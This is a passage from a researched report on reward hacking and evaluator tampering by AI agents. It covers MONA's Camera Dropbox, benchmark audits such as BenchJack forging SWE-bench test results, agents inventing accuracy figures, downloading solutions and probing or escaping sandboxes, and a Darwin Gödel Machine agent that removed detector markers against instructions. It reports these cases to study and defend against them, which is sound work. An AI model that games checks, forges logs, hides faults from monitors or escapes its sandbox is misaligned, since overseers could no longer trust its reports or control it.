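| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
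| Standard, with secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates a value for each action and usually picks the highest, whereas policy gradient methods adjust each action's probability directly. Most of the improvement over standard learning came from myopic approval. Decoupling then removed the rest of the excess tampering in the policy gradient agent. It also raised the agent's return by 0.3, but that is within the variation between training runs, and each method had only two runs. In a separate test on 1,000 small random problems with no 3D world, the decoupled policy gradient agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own return on every problem, while the ordinary approval agent did so on 35% of them.

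The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. It did not specifically penalize tampering, so the low rates don't depend on a supervisor that can recognize tampering, though they do depend on one that has already learned which actions lead to apples.

### Where the cancellation fails

The derivation assumes that the corruption does not depend on which action the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Changing how tampering works in the example shows how much depends on it:

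| Effect of tampering | Expected feedback on work | Expected feedback on tampering | Lead of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to any answer | 1 + 5p | 5p | 1 |
| Replaces any answer with 5 | 1 + 4p | 5p | 1 − p |
| Adds 5 only to answers about tampering | 1 | 5p | 1 − 5p |

If tampering replaces every answer with a 5, working's lead over tampering shrinks as tampering becomes more common, but it doesn't reverse. If tampering improves only the answers about itself, the lead disappears at p = 0.2. An agent that tampers 10% of the time gets an average of 1 for working and 0.5 for tampering, so it learns to work. An agent that tampers 30% of the time gets 1 for working and 1.5 for tampering, so it tampers more, which widens the gap. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent rarely chooses them, which is consistent with this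 arithmetic.

Both kinds of corruption could occur at a support desk where a reviewer scores proposed actions. If the agent changes a setting so that the form adds 5 to every score, decoupling cancels the effect. But if the agent adds a line to the reviewer's handbook saying staff may mark tickets "resolved" without checking, the reviewer will approve of false marking and score everything else as before. This second case matches the last row of the table, and it seems the more natural way to influence a person.

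Independence can also fail over the course of training. The agent draws its two actions independently at each step, but both come from the same policy, which changes. Suppose training has two equally long phases, with p = 0.9 in the first and p = 0.1 in the second. The expected feedback is 5.5 for work and 4.5 for tampering in the first phase, and 1.5 and 0.5 in the second. Work gets 1 more than tampering in both phases. But the agent asks about tampering mostly in the first phase, when all feedback is high, and about work mostly in the second. Averaged over all the agent's questions about each action, the expected feedback is 4.1 for tampering and 1.9 for work.

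Q-learning keeps running averages of this kind, so it needs a correction that gives more weight to answers to questions the agent rarely asks. Uesato and colleagues tested this in a two-action example where tampering adds 10. The agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% of runs without it, and no runs with ordinary approval.

Decoupling also makes feedback harder to give, because the supervisor has to judge actions the agent did not take by imagining what they would have led to. The answers are also noisy. In the first example with p = 0.2, a question about work returns 1 most of the time and 6 when the agent happens to have tampered. The standard deviation is 2, twice the lead of 1. The agent needs about 32 answers about each action to bring the standard error of the difference down to half the lead, but would need only one answer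 about each if it never tampered. If tampering added 50, it would need about 3,200. The agents on Unlock Door trained for roughly 100 million steps with a simulated supervisor, and no person could answer that many questions.

### A box in front of the camera

The question of how to remove the incentive to tamper is still open. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, return to it with a method close to the ordinary approval agent of 2020. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step i the agent maximizes

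rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets feedback on the action it actually takes, so the method does without decoupling. It aims at cheating that needs several steps, where an early action sets up a payoff that comes later.

One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is based on a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong. It is a gridworld, usually 4 by 4, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designer wants exactly one box in the hole, and uses a score hidden from the agent that gives +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box.

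The agent can push a box into the camera's line of sight and then put both boxes in the hole. If the honest route takes 6 steps and this one takes 14, the agent earns 0.94 for the first and 1.86 for the second, although the designer's scoring gives nothing for two boxes. Blocking the camera contaminates the input to the rule that ends the episode, so the episode continues after it should have stopped, even though the camera still works and the rule hasn't changed.

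An ordinary agent learns to do this because its algorithm credits the early push with the reward for the second box. A MONA agent's algorithm doesn't give the push that credit. Pushing a box in front of the camera incurs an immediate penalty of 0.01, and the overseer sees no benefit in the move. Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer by calculating how well a policy that delivers only one box would do from each position, then adding random noise to imitate imperfect judgement.

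With one step of lookahead and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box as intended. With a longer horizon, meaning more steps to optimize over, it blocked the camera more often. Noisier approval made the one-step agent worse at the task, so it needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance without cheating. In a variant where blocking the view took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe. However, a real-world designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes and would have to guess low.

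These results came from an exact planning method, but training a neural network gave the same pattern. Over ten trials, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, while MONA converged on delivering one box. When MONA training started from a policy that always cheated, the agent unlearned the behaviour, so the method does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

### The performance given up

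MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't try to maximize the total. Whether this is a real loss depends on how good the measure is. In another experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent, when asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Its measured score was lower over training as a whole, but its code did better on held-out tests.

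MONA loses performance when the measure is right but the overseer can't see why a good move is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, and an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think better monitoring is enough. They present it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer follow.

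They also tested an approach they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. They let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used its result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer to predict whether an action would help. The task was to summarize a loan application and then decide on it from the summary alone. The agent was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but in the invented data nationality always predicted the right answer. With approval from an overseer's judgement, the agent wrote neutral summaries. With approval from the frozen model's results, it learned to write more or less favourable summaries depending on nationality, which swayed the frozen model's decisions without any change to the model itself.

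This is a warning about approval that depends on outcomes. It doesn't refute the 2020 method, in which the supervisor scored actions without observing their outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues think decoupled approval has a similar aim to their own work but makes stronger assumptions.

Neither method prevents every shortcut. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a bad action look promising to a human rater. It can also cheat within a single step. In the programming task, it could write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the stored answers. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. In Camera Dropbox, a step is a move to the next cell, and blocking the camera takes several moves. If an agent could submit a whole program as one action, it could block the camera and collect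 the reward in the same step.

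## Coding tasks graded inside the agent's workspace

Coding agents submit whole programs, and the evaluator that scores them is usually a program too. If the evaluator, or anything it reads, is in the folder where the agent works, the agent can change its score with the same tools it uses for the task. Some benchmarks have left the scoring script where the agent can edit it. Others protect the script and the tests but run them where the agent's code can alter the results.

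### A scoring script the agent can edit

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gives an agent a machine-learning model to improve. The agent edits the code, the benchmark trains the model, and a scoring script measures its performance on test examples that training should not use. The three tasks are judging credit risk from tables, recognizing objects in small photographs, and telling positive sentences from negative ones. Each run starts in a fresh workspace, a folder with its own copy of the training script, the scoring script and the data.

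The agent can cheat by rewriting the scoring script, which is direct tampering, or by letting the training script read the test answers, which is leakage. Suppose a model trained without cheating gets 80 of 100 test examples right. If the agent edits the scoring script to print 95%, an untouched copy still returns 80%, and the 15-point gap exposes the edit. If the agent instead trains the model on the test answers, both scripts may return 95%, so the benchmark also logs the files that the training script opens.

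A gap between the reported and the trusted score alone doesn't prove cheating. The two scores differed in 7 of 120 control runs with one language model and 4 of 120 with the other, although the control runs changed no files. Atinafu and Cohen label such cases inconclusive unless the file log or a changed fingerprint of the scoring script provides further evidence. Under this rule, their detectors flagged none of the control runs as cheating.

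The researchers compare four "trust regimes", which differ in what the agent can affect. Under evaluator locking, the agent can still edit the scoring script in its workspace, but the benchmark ignores that script and scores the model with a copy kept outside the workspace. A separate restriction stops the training script from opening test data. The table gives the share of runs in which each kind of cheating succeeded, first for attacks that the researchers scripted and then for agents that they asked only to improve the score.

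| Regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Unscripted tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both restrictions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unscripted agents tried to tamper in half of their runs and never opened test data during training. Locking the evaluator necessarily ended successful tampering, because the agent's version of the script no longer affected the score. The more useful result is that neither restriction reduced the kind of cheating it didn't target.

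The figure of one half is weak evidence about current agents. The two language models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen with about 7 billion parameters, are small and old. The rate also pools two agent designs that ran equally often, so one design could have edited the script in every run and the other in none. And any change to how the script computes or reports the score counts as an attempt, whatever the reason. The edits did raise reported scores well above the trusted ones, though. Even the trusted score is fully reliable only under a lock, because without one the agent can also edit the reference script.

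Locking lengthened the unscripted agents' median run by about 25–31%. In the control runs, both restrictions together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the agents evaluating their models repeatedly, which triggers additional trusted checks. Blocking test data alone lengthened runs by a few percent at most.

This kind of lock protects the script during a run, which is different from keeping the script unchanged between releases. It protects only the script. If a locked script loaded the test answers from a file in the workspace, the agent could replace those answers with its model's predictions, and the script would correctly count 100 matches out of 100. Atinafu and Cohen leave the study of falsified workspace datasets to future work.

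### Intact tests, altered results

SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified, has a weakness of this sort. The agent submits its bug fix as a patch, a list of changes to the project's files. The benchmark applies the patch in a container (a closed-off software environment), restores the official test files, and runs the tests. The test software writes a log of which tests passed. A grading program then reads the log and gives the agent credit for fixing the bug if the log shows that all the required tests passed.

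Restoring the test files defeated the edits that CAISI found in its logs. However, Wang and colleagues explain that the benchmark restores only the files on its list, and a patch can also add new ones. Test software automatically loads certain supporting files, and code in those files can change the results it reports. The log then lists failing tests as passed, even though the official tests are in place and the grading program is unchanged. Wang and colleagues used this weakness to pass all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without fixing any bugs.

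In security engineering, a "trust boundary" is the line between data a program can rely on and data it has to check. SWE-bench's grading program relies on the log from a container that runs both the tests and the agent's patch, so the agent can influence the log. The boundary is in the wrong place because it puts the agent's code on the trusted side.

In the notation score = *E*(*r*(*w*)), *E* is the grading program and *r* is the process of running the tests and writing the log. The added file changes *r*, so this is indirect contamination. Someone who counts the test software as part of the evaluator could reasonably call it direct tampering.

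Solutions have also leaked to models on SWE-bench. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4%, but according to Wang and colleagues, it got about a quarter of its correct answers by searching the project's version history and copying the official fixes. Excluding those answers, its score would have been about 61%, assuming it could not have solved any of those tasks without copying.

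### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues found the ten benchmarks' flaws with BenchJack, a coding agent with instructions for attacking a benchmark. BenchJack first maps where data controlled by the tested agent enters the evaluator. It then searches the code for eight kinds of flaw, writes an attack, and revises the attack until the score stops rising. The attack must go through the benchmark's official procedure and can't alter the benchmark beforehand. It can use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run.

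BenchJack reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without doing the tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it could hack about a third of the tasks. The number of flaws is a poor guide to the damage, because most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and even dozens of single-task flaws barely change the total. The two most common causes of successful attacks were an environment shared by agent and evaluator, and reliance on output the agent could influence. Either can expose an entire benchmark.

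An earlier audit by a Berkeley team covered eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's attacks scored 100% on six of them but only 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. BenchJack later hacked all 369 OSWorld tasks. Figures like these are best read as minimums, because a more skilled attacker might score higher.

Wang and colleagues then gave the attacks and the list of flaws to a second coding agent, which repaired the benchmarks, and BenchJack attacked again. Almost all of the original attacks stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. The first round of repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. The researchers continued with those four for three rounds.

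| Benchmark | Before repair | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench (mixed agent tasks) | 33% (300 of 903) | 15% (135) | under 10% |
| OSWorld (desktop computing) | 100% (369 of 369) | 8% (29) | 0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer coding tasks) | 100% (731 of 731) | 23% (171) | under 10% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 100% (812 of 812) | under 50% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues summarize this as a fall from near 100% to under 10%, although AgentBench started at 33%. "Hackable" here covers every route to an undeserved score. The WebArena attack, for instance, relied on leakage, because the agent's browser could open the files containing the answers. In the 29 OSWorld tasks that remained hackable after one round, the right answer is that the task can't be done. An agent could still give that answer after only pretending to try, which exploits the scoring rule without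 falsifying any record.

Repairs achieved little on several of the other benchmarks. All 17 tasks in FrontierSWE, a set of very long coding tasks, were hackable both before and after the repair. The agent and grader take turns in the same environment, where the agent has administrator rights, so any later check depends on files and tools the agent may already have changed. SWE-bench Verified also remained highly hackable after its repair. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a new design, because adding code to the old one can't move the trust boundary.

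An attack rate of 0% means that BenchJack found no further attack. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a different attacker might find one. The audit also doesn't show how often models cheat when nobody has told them to look for flaws. Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs. Developers still use the benchmark, and *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of up to 97.0% on it. Nothing in the audit suggests that models got those scores by cheating, but a high score alone doesn't rule that out, because an agent that fixed nothing could have scored 100%.

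### Grading in a clean copy

The basic repair for coding tasks is to separate the place where the agent works from the place where the grader measures the work. It has four steps:

1. The grader takes only the patch out of the workspace and discards everything else. Any altered tools, running programs or forged result files stay behind.
2. It applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a new container. If the patch doesn't apply properly, the agent fails the task.
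3. It restores the official tests and removes any added files that could change how they run. It has to do this after applying the patch, because otherwise the patch could overwrite the tests again.
4. It runs the tests, and a program outside the container records the results. That program ignores any verdict file written inside and counts missing results as failures.

The repaired version of SWE-bench Pro follows this pattern closely. It also cuts off the container's network access and gives the tests a read-only copy of the grading files. Applying patches in a container and restoring test files can't be enough on their own, because the original SWE-bench procedure already did both.

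Recording results outside the workspace works best when the outside program can recalculate them. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the grader reads a single output folder and checks the contents against its own calculations on data the agent hasn't seen. One task asks the agent to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script in its workspace, worked out that the script never loaded the model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. The submission passed every check in the workspace, but the outside grader found the fabrication when it recalculated the results. The invented figures are a simple case of indirect contamination because the checking script was intact and correctly confirmed that the figures were present.

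The same benchmark compares an ordinary environment with a hardened one across 13 models. In the ordinary version, modelled on common practice, the grading scripts and some revealing data about the task sit near the agent's files. Hardening reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Stricter boundaries around the grader reduced exploits by 41.5% when used alone, and restricting the agent's access to files reduced them by 36.9%. All the measures together, which also included randomizing intermediate results and verifying each step, reduced exploits by 87.7%, so the stricter grader boundaries account for only part of the reduction.

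### The patch still runs beside the tests

The grader can discard the agent's workspace, but it still has to run the agent's code to test it. In many projects, a test calls a function in the patched code and checks the answer within the same running program, so the patched code may be able to interfere with the check or with the report of its result. If it does, the log will be false even if a recorder outside the container copies it exactly.

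This is roughly what happened in SWE-bench Pro after the first repair. The repair deleted suspicious files by name and location, but BenchJack could still hack 171 of the 731 tasks by using names or locations the repair had missed. All 171 were among the 266 tasks from three Python projects, so BenchJack could still hack about 64% of the Python tasks. The same approach did not work on the other 465 tasks, whose projects use different test software.

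The repair made cheating harder. The new scoring rule rejects a run if any required test appears as failed anywhere in the results, so adding a false "passed" to the log is no longer enough. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker now has to prevent the real test from running.

A stronger separation puts the tests and the expected answers in one program and the agent's code in another. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists. The test program sends the list 3, 1, 2 and compares the agent's answer with 1, 2, 3. If the agent's code ran in the same program, it might alter the comparison so that it always succeeds. Separation limits the code to returning an answer, which passes only if it is right. When the agent has never seen the test lists, the practical way to get the answers right is to sort them.

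In SkillsBench, another audited benchmark, Wang and colleagues made this kind of change to a task that involves finding similar chemicals. That task was one of nine that withstood the next attack, while the other 79 remained hackable. The approach suits programs with simple inputs and outputs. It would be harder to use on an existing software project whose tests inspect the code's internals, because somebody would have to rewrite those tests.

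### How developers protect training tasks

Developers also use coding tasks of this kind for training, where an agent may get far more opportunities to find a flaw. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) from Reflection, the AI company that built Beam, describes a reinforcement learning run that generated more than 100 million task attempts in four weeks. At that scale, a loophole that turns up once in a million attempts would turn up about 100 times. Reflection lists an outside test for reward hacking among its checks before release.

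In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they protected 147 training environments. They searched the logs for cheating every one to three days and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Their agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where they could rewrite almost any file, so the researchers trusted nothing inside it. They kept the reference answers on a separate server and brought hidden tests into the sandbox only when an agent submitted its work.

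The server also checks for altered tools and test inputs. At the start of a task, it records the files and when each one last changed, then compares that record with a new one both before and after grading. An agent can forge a file's modification date, but the system keeps a second timestamp that the agent doesn't have permission to reset, so the check still detects replaced files.

Zarov and colleagues rejected simpler designs. Checking the inspection tools' fingerprints would be circular if the tools that calculate the fingerprints were in the same sandbox. Running everything on the trusted server would put the agent's code next to the reference answers. They also decided against stopping the grading with an error whenever a protective barrier failed, because an agent could break the barrier on purpose to end the session without a grade, which may be better for the agent than a bad grade.

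They don't consider a separate grading sandbox sufficient either, because it limits what a program can do while it runs but not what the program contains. One of their tasks was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One agent used a standard compiler, which was in the sandbox for other steps, to work out the results for the public test programs and stored them in a table. To catch such tables, the grader renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs, but the agent had designed its table to ignore both changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

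Deeper changes to the test programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time, and Zarov and colleagues consider newly generated programs the complete solution. The results were accurate, since the submitted program did produce the right outputs for the programs it recognized. The clean copy, the restored tests and the outside recorder would all have worked as intended and still given an undeserved score.

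Leakage was their most widespread problem. In 60 environments, feedback or error messages revealed some of the reference material to the agent. Fixing one leak could lead agents to another. After the researchers removed the official solutions from the version histories of one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the solution from the code-sharing site GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Some tasks need the internet to install software, so the researchers now allow or block individual addresses and types of request.

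Stricter checks can also cause problems. Zarov and colleagues had to fix graders or checks in 23 environments that blocked honest programs or hid results. In training, a wrong score of zero teaches the agent to avoid good work. They therefore treat runtime warnings as information for people to review, and they test a check on real runs before relying on it.

These protections depend on the sandbox, and Everitt and colleagues doubted that isolation would keep up with more capable agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the underlying platform in 25 of their environments, for instance by trying to shut down the program that ran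 the agents' commands. Those attempts ended only the agents' own sessions, and the researchers found no agent that obtained login credentials.

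## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the logs its evaluator read

Those coding agents could change the files in their workspace, but a developer had written the program that ran them and recorded what they did. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent rewrites that program as well. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding tasks, because in practice nobody can prove that a change to such a system will improve it.

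### How the agent rewrites itself

The system starts with one simple coding agent. It consists of a language model (a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a program around the model that gives it a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores improve an agent's chances, and so does having few children.
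2. The parent's benchmark logs go back to it, and it proposes a new feature on the basis of them.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system scores the new agent on coding tasks, and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code.

A low-scoring agent can therefore stay in the archive, but it is less likely to become a parent. The model itself never changes, and the agents can't edit the code that keeps the archive and picks the parents.

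After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks the researchers used, while the first agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the best agent solved 28.9% and the first agent 14.2%. The Polyglot result is better evidence of real improvement because that benchmark played no part in this agent's development, so a trick that worked only on SWE-bench would not have helped.

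### A test run that never happened

When its input grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one example, it was supposed to test a change to Django, a framework for building websites. It ran no tests, but wrote a log showing six tests passing in a total of 0.001 seconds. Claude explained that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the database program.

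Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the research, reports on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log then became part of the agent's context (the text the model receives before each step). As a result, the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

The page lists this among the cases where the system hacked its reward function. However, SWE-bench runs the official tests itself, so the invented log couldn't earn credit for a broken fix. The log misled the agent's own check of its work, which is indirect contamination on a small scale. Zhang and colleagues link the invented log to very long inputs, which suggests an error, though a deliberate fabrication would have had the same effect on later steps.

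### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this fault and replaced the usual score with one for avoiding invented tool calls. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents tool calls on one task is likely to do so on others. An agent earned one point on a task if its log contained no invented tool calls, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

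To detect invented calls, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that makes up a tool call tends to imitate the real ones, including their markers. The detector therefore searched Claude's ordinary text for markers and flagged an invented call if it found any.

The system ran for 150 rounds and produced one new agent in each. Two of them stood out:

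| Agent | Score (maximum 2.0) | What Zhang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| No. 96 | 1.67 | Reduced invented tool calls to some extent, without cheating |
| No. 114 | 2.0 | Still had the problem, but no longer wrote the markers |

A score of 1.67 could mean 2 points on two tasks and 1 on the third. The agents that led to no. 96 first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies. One remedy deleted a tool call from Claude's text if the program determined that the tool had not run. This is borderline between a repair and a trick, because the deletion removes what the detector looks for but also keeps the false log, which caused the harm, from reaching later steps.

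Agent 114 was only two changes away from the first agent. Its program still recorded each tool's name, input and result, but in a new format without the markers. A comment in the code describes the change as "structured format instead of text markers". The agent made this change despite an instruction not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues call the result objective hacking, which means raising a measurable score without solving the underlying problem. They document this one case in detail, and Sakana AI writes that it happened "in some cases", but neither gives a rate.

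The detector's code was hidden from the agents while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see this code. Hiding it may have helped but couldn't protect the markers, because the code that wrote them was part of the program each agent was editing.

The researchers found the problem by reading the changes to the code, as the score showed no sign of it. The archive records how each agent differs from its parent, and agent 114 had only two changes to read. The agents could edit the log but not the archive, so evidence of the changes survived. Sakana AI considers this case easy to detect but wants more work on preventing such attempts.

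If nobody had checked, the perfect score would have made agent 114 a likely parent. Its descendants would have inherited a program that writes no markers, and the detector would have missed their invented tool calls too, until one of them happened to restore the markers. A system that selects parents by score favours any change that hides faults from the detector, even one intended to tidy up the log.

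### When no evidence counts as good behaviour

In the notation score = *E*(*r*(*w*)), the work *w* is the agent's actual use of its tools, *r* is the code that writes the log, and *E* is the detector. Agent 114 changed *r* but not *E*, so this is indirect contamination. Sakana AI describes the change as sabotage of the detection function, and a reader who counts the markers as part of the detector could call it direct tampering. Either way, the researchers had left part of the measurement code inside the program they were measuring.

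The detector checked only for signs of failure, so it gave the same result for a log with no invented calls and a log whose invented calls carried no markers. A support desk would have the same problem if it scored an agent by the number of complaints in a folder the agent could edit. An empty folder could mean that customers were satisfied or that the agent had deleted their complaints.

One repair is to treat missing markers as a failure. Another is to take the log away from the agent's program and have a separate tool runner, which the agent can't edit, record every command it carries out. The evaluator can then compare the tool calls in Claude's text with the runner's record. The table shows the verdict on invented calls under each rule, with wrong verdicts marked:

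| What happens in the run | Original rule | Missing markers also fail | Separate runner writes the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls, markers present | pass | pass | pass |
| Invented call, markers present | fail | fail | fail |
| Invented call, no markers | pass (wrong) | fail | fail |
| Real calls, no markers | pass | fail (wrong) | pass |
| Agent's program logs a call it never made, with markers | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | fail |

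If missing markers had counted as failure, agent 114 would have lost the first point on all three tasks and couldn't have earned the second. Its score would have been 0 instead of 2.0, leaving agent 96 in the lead. This rule takes little effort to apply and removes the reward for dropping the markers, but it also fails an agent that uses its tools properly and only changes the log format. Leaving such a run ungraded would be more lenient, but Zarov and colleagues rejected a similar option because agents could exploit it.

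This rule also can't detect forgery, because an agent's program that writes its own markers can write them for a tool that never ran, as the last row shows. Only the separate runner gets all five cases right, because its record depends on which commands ran. In the published system, the code that called the tools and the code that logged the calls were both in the agent's editable program, so the runner would have to be a new component outside it.

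The runner's log has limits too. The evaluator must recognise claims of tool calls in ordinary text, which the markers had made easy. It could check that a test command ran whenever Claude reports test results, but it might miss a report with unexpected wording. The log also shows only that a command ran, not that it was useful. An agent could collect the second point by running a trivial command at every step, and the fault would lie in the scoring rule because the log would still be accurate.

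### Protected logs in newer systems

Developers now often call the program around a model its harness, and several systems from 2026 let a model improve a harness. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey this work and recommend keeping grading scripts, tests and append-only logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. A program can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or delete old ones. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which self-improving agents frequently weakened tests or edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change. Another audit found that agents in commercial coding harnesses could delete their own logs.

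Protected storage prevents that kind of deletion, but it would not have stopped agent 114, which deleted no old entries but changed what its program wrote from then on. An append-only log keeps false or incomplete entries as well as true ones, so it also matters which program writes to it.

Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, present a harness that an agent can edit in the middle of a task. They divide it into an editable layer, which includes the prompts and tools, and a protected layer, which holds the history of messages, tool calls and results. If H(dₜ) is the history at step t, the protected layer guarantees that

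H(dₜ) ≼ H(dₜ₊₁),

which means that the old history is always the beginning of the new one. If the protected layer itself records each command on its way to the sandbox, the agent can't add a test run that never happened. If the layer relies on the editable tools to report what they did, they can still report it falsely.

Exo also has a guardian, a protected check that decides whether an edited version may take over. By default, the guardian checks only that the new version builds. Agent 114 ran well enough to complete its three tasks, so it would presumably have passed. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stronger guardians that would have a language model inspect the change or try it in a copy of the environment, but leave them to future work. They also acknowledge that their guarantees don't ensure better behaviour. Their experiments measure cost and correctness, not resistance to tampering.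 On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, self-editing cut the model cost of new tasks by 61% while the pass rate stayed at 96.9%, which shows that the protected layer allows useful edits.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents look for better solutions to open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. The agents work in isolated workspaces and submit solutions to a separate evaluator, whose grading details are hidden from them. Hiding the details mainly guards against leakage, and the separation protects the evaluator itself. The agents still share files of past attempts, notes and reusable procedures, and can add to them. If one agent wrote a false test result in a note, the others could rely on it, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on its invented log. The main comparisons measure solution quality. For example, four agents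 together reduced one program's running time from the previous best of 1,363 processor cycles to 1,103. These results don't show how much the separation contributes.

Shah and Kathrotia ran their own experiment, comparing five ways of running or improving a simple harness. They graded every method's bug fixes outside the sandbox, so the results can't show what outside grading prevents. One result does bear on the instruction that agent 114 ignored. In one method, the optimizer could only add written rules for the model, and its first rule forbade finishing without a tested change. On 20 tasks from the Django project, the number of runs that finished without verification rose from 3 to 6. Another version, which used code to block such exits, had no such runs. The numbers are small and the runs involved no apparent cheating, but they fit Zhang and colleagues' experience that an instruction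 alone is a weak safeguard.

### An audit that caught hidden answers

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing its safeguards. The benchmark measures how well one model, the evolver, can improve another model's harness. The evolver has up to 20 attempts and gets scores on 160 practice tasks. The harness is then frozen, and its final score comes from 448 other tasks.

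The evolver needs to learn from failures, so it can read the practice answers, scores and run logs. But it can write only to the harness it is improving and to a scratch area. Each test run gets a read-only copy of the harness, a task without its answer, and a fresh workspace. The scoring code, the task lists and the count of attempts stay on the host computer, outside the sandboxes. Unlike the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolver can't edit the harness it runs in.

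Some tasks require web searches, so a model could find the benchmark's answers online. Huang and colleagues used a scanner that looks for known signs of benchmark answers in the material a model retrieves, and they scored a run zero if they confirmed a match. The scanner has the same weakness as the detector that agent 114 evaded, because it finds nothing if a model paraphrases or encodes the answers. The researchers therefore also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review the complete logs of every run. It found that one of the nine evolvers, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner in this way. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the model's result.

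The case shows why it is useful to keep full logs that a second reviewer can read, although the review could have missed better-hidden answers. It provides less evidence on the effect of separating the scoring code, because Huang and colleagues never ran the benchmark without that separation. Atinafu and Cohen did test their agents with and without an evaluator lock, but those agents could not rewrite the programs that ran them.

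## A signup page scored by the agent's account and by measured signups

The official tests can usually settle whether an agent has fixed a bug, but no test of a web page's code can show how many people will sign up, because that depends on the visitors. Someone who lets an agent revise the page repeatedly still needs an evaluator to decide which changes to keep. The evaluator could count signups, but reading the agent's own description of its work, or the changed files, takes the least effort.

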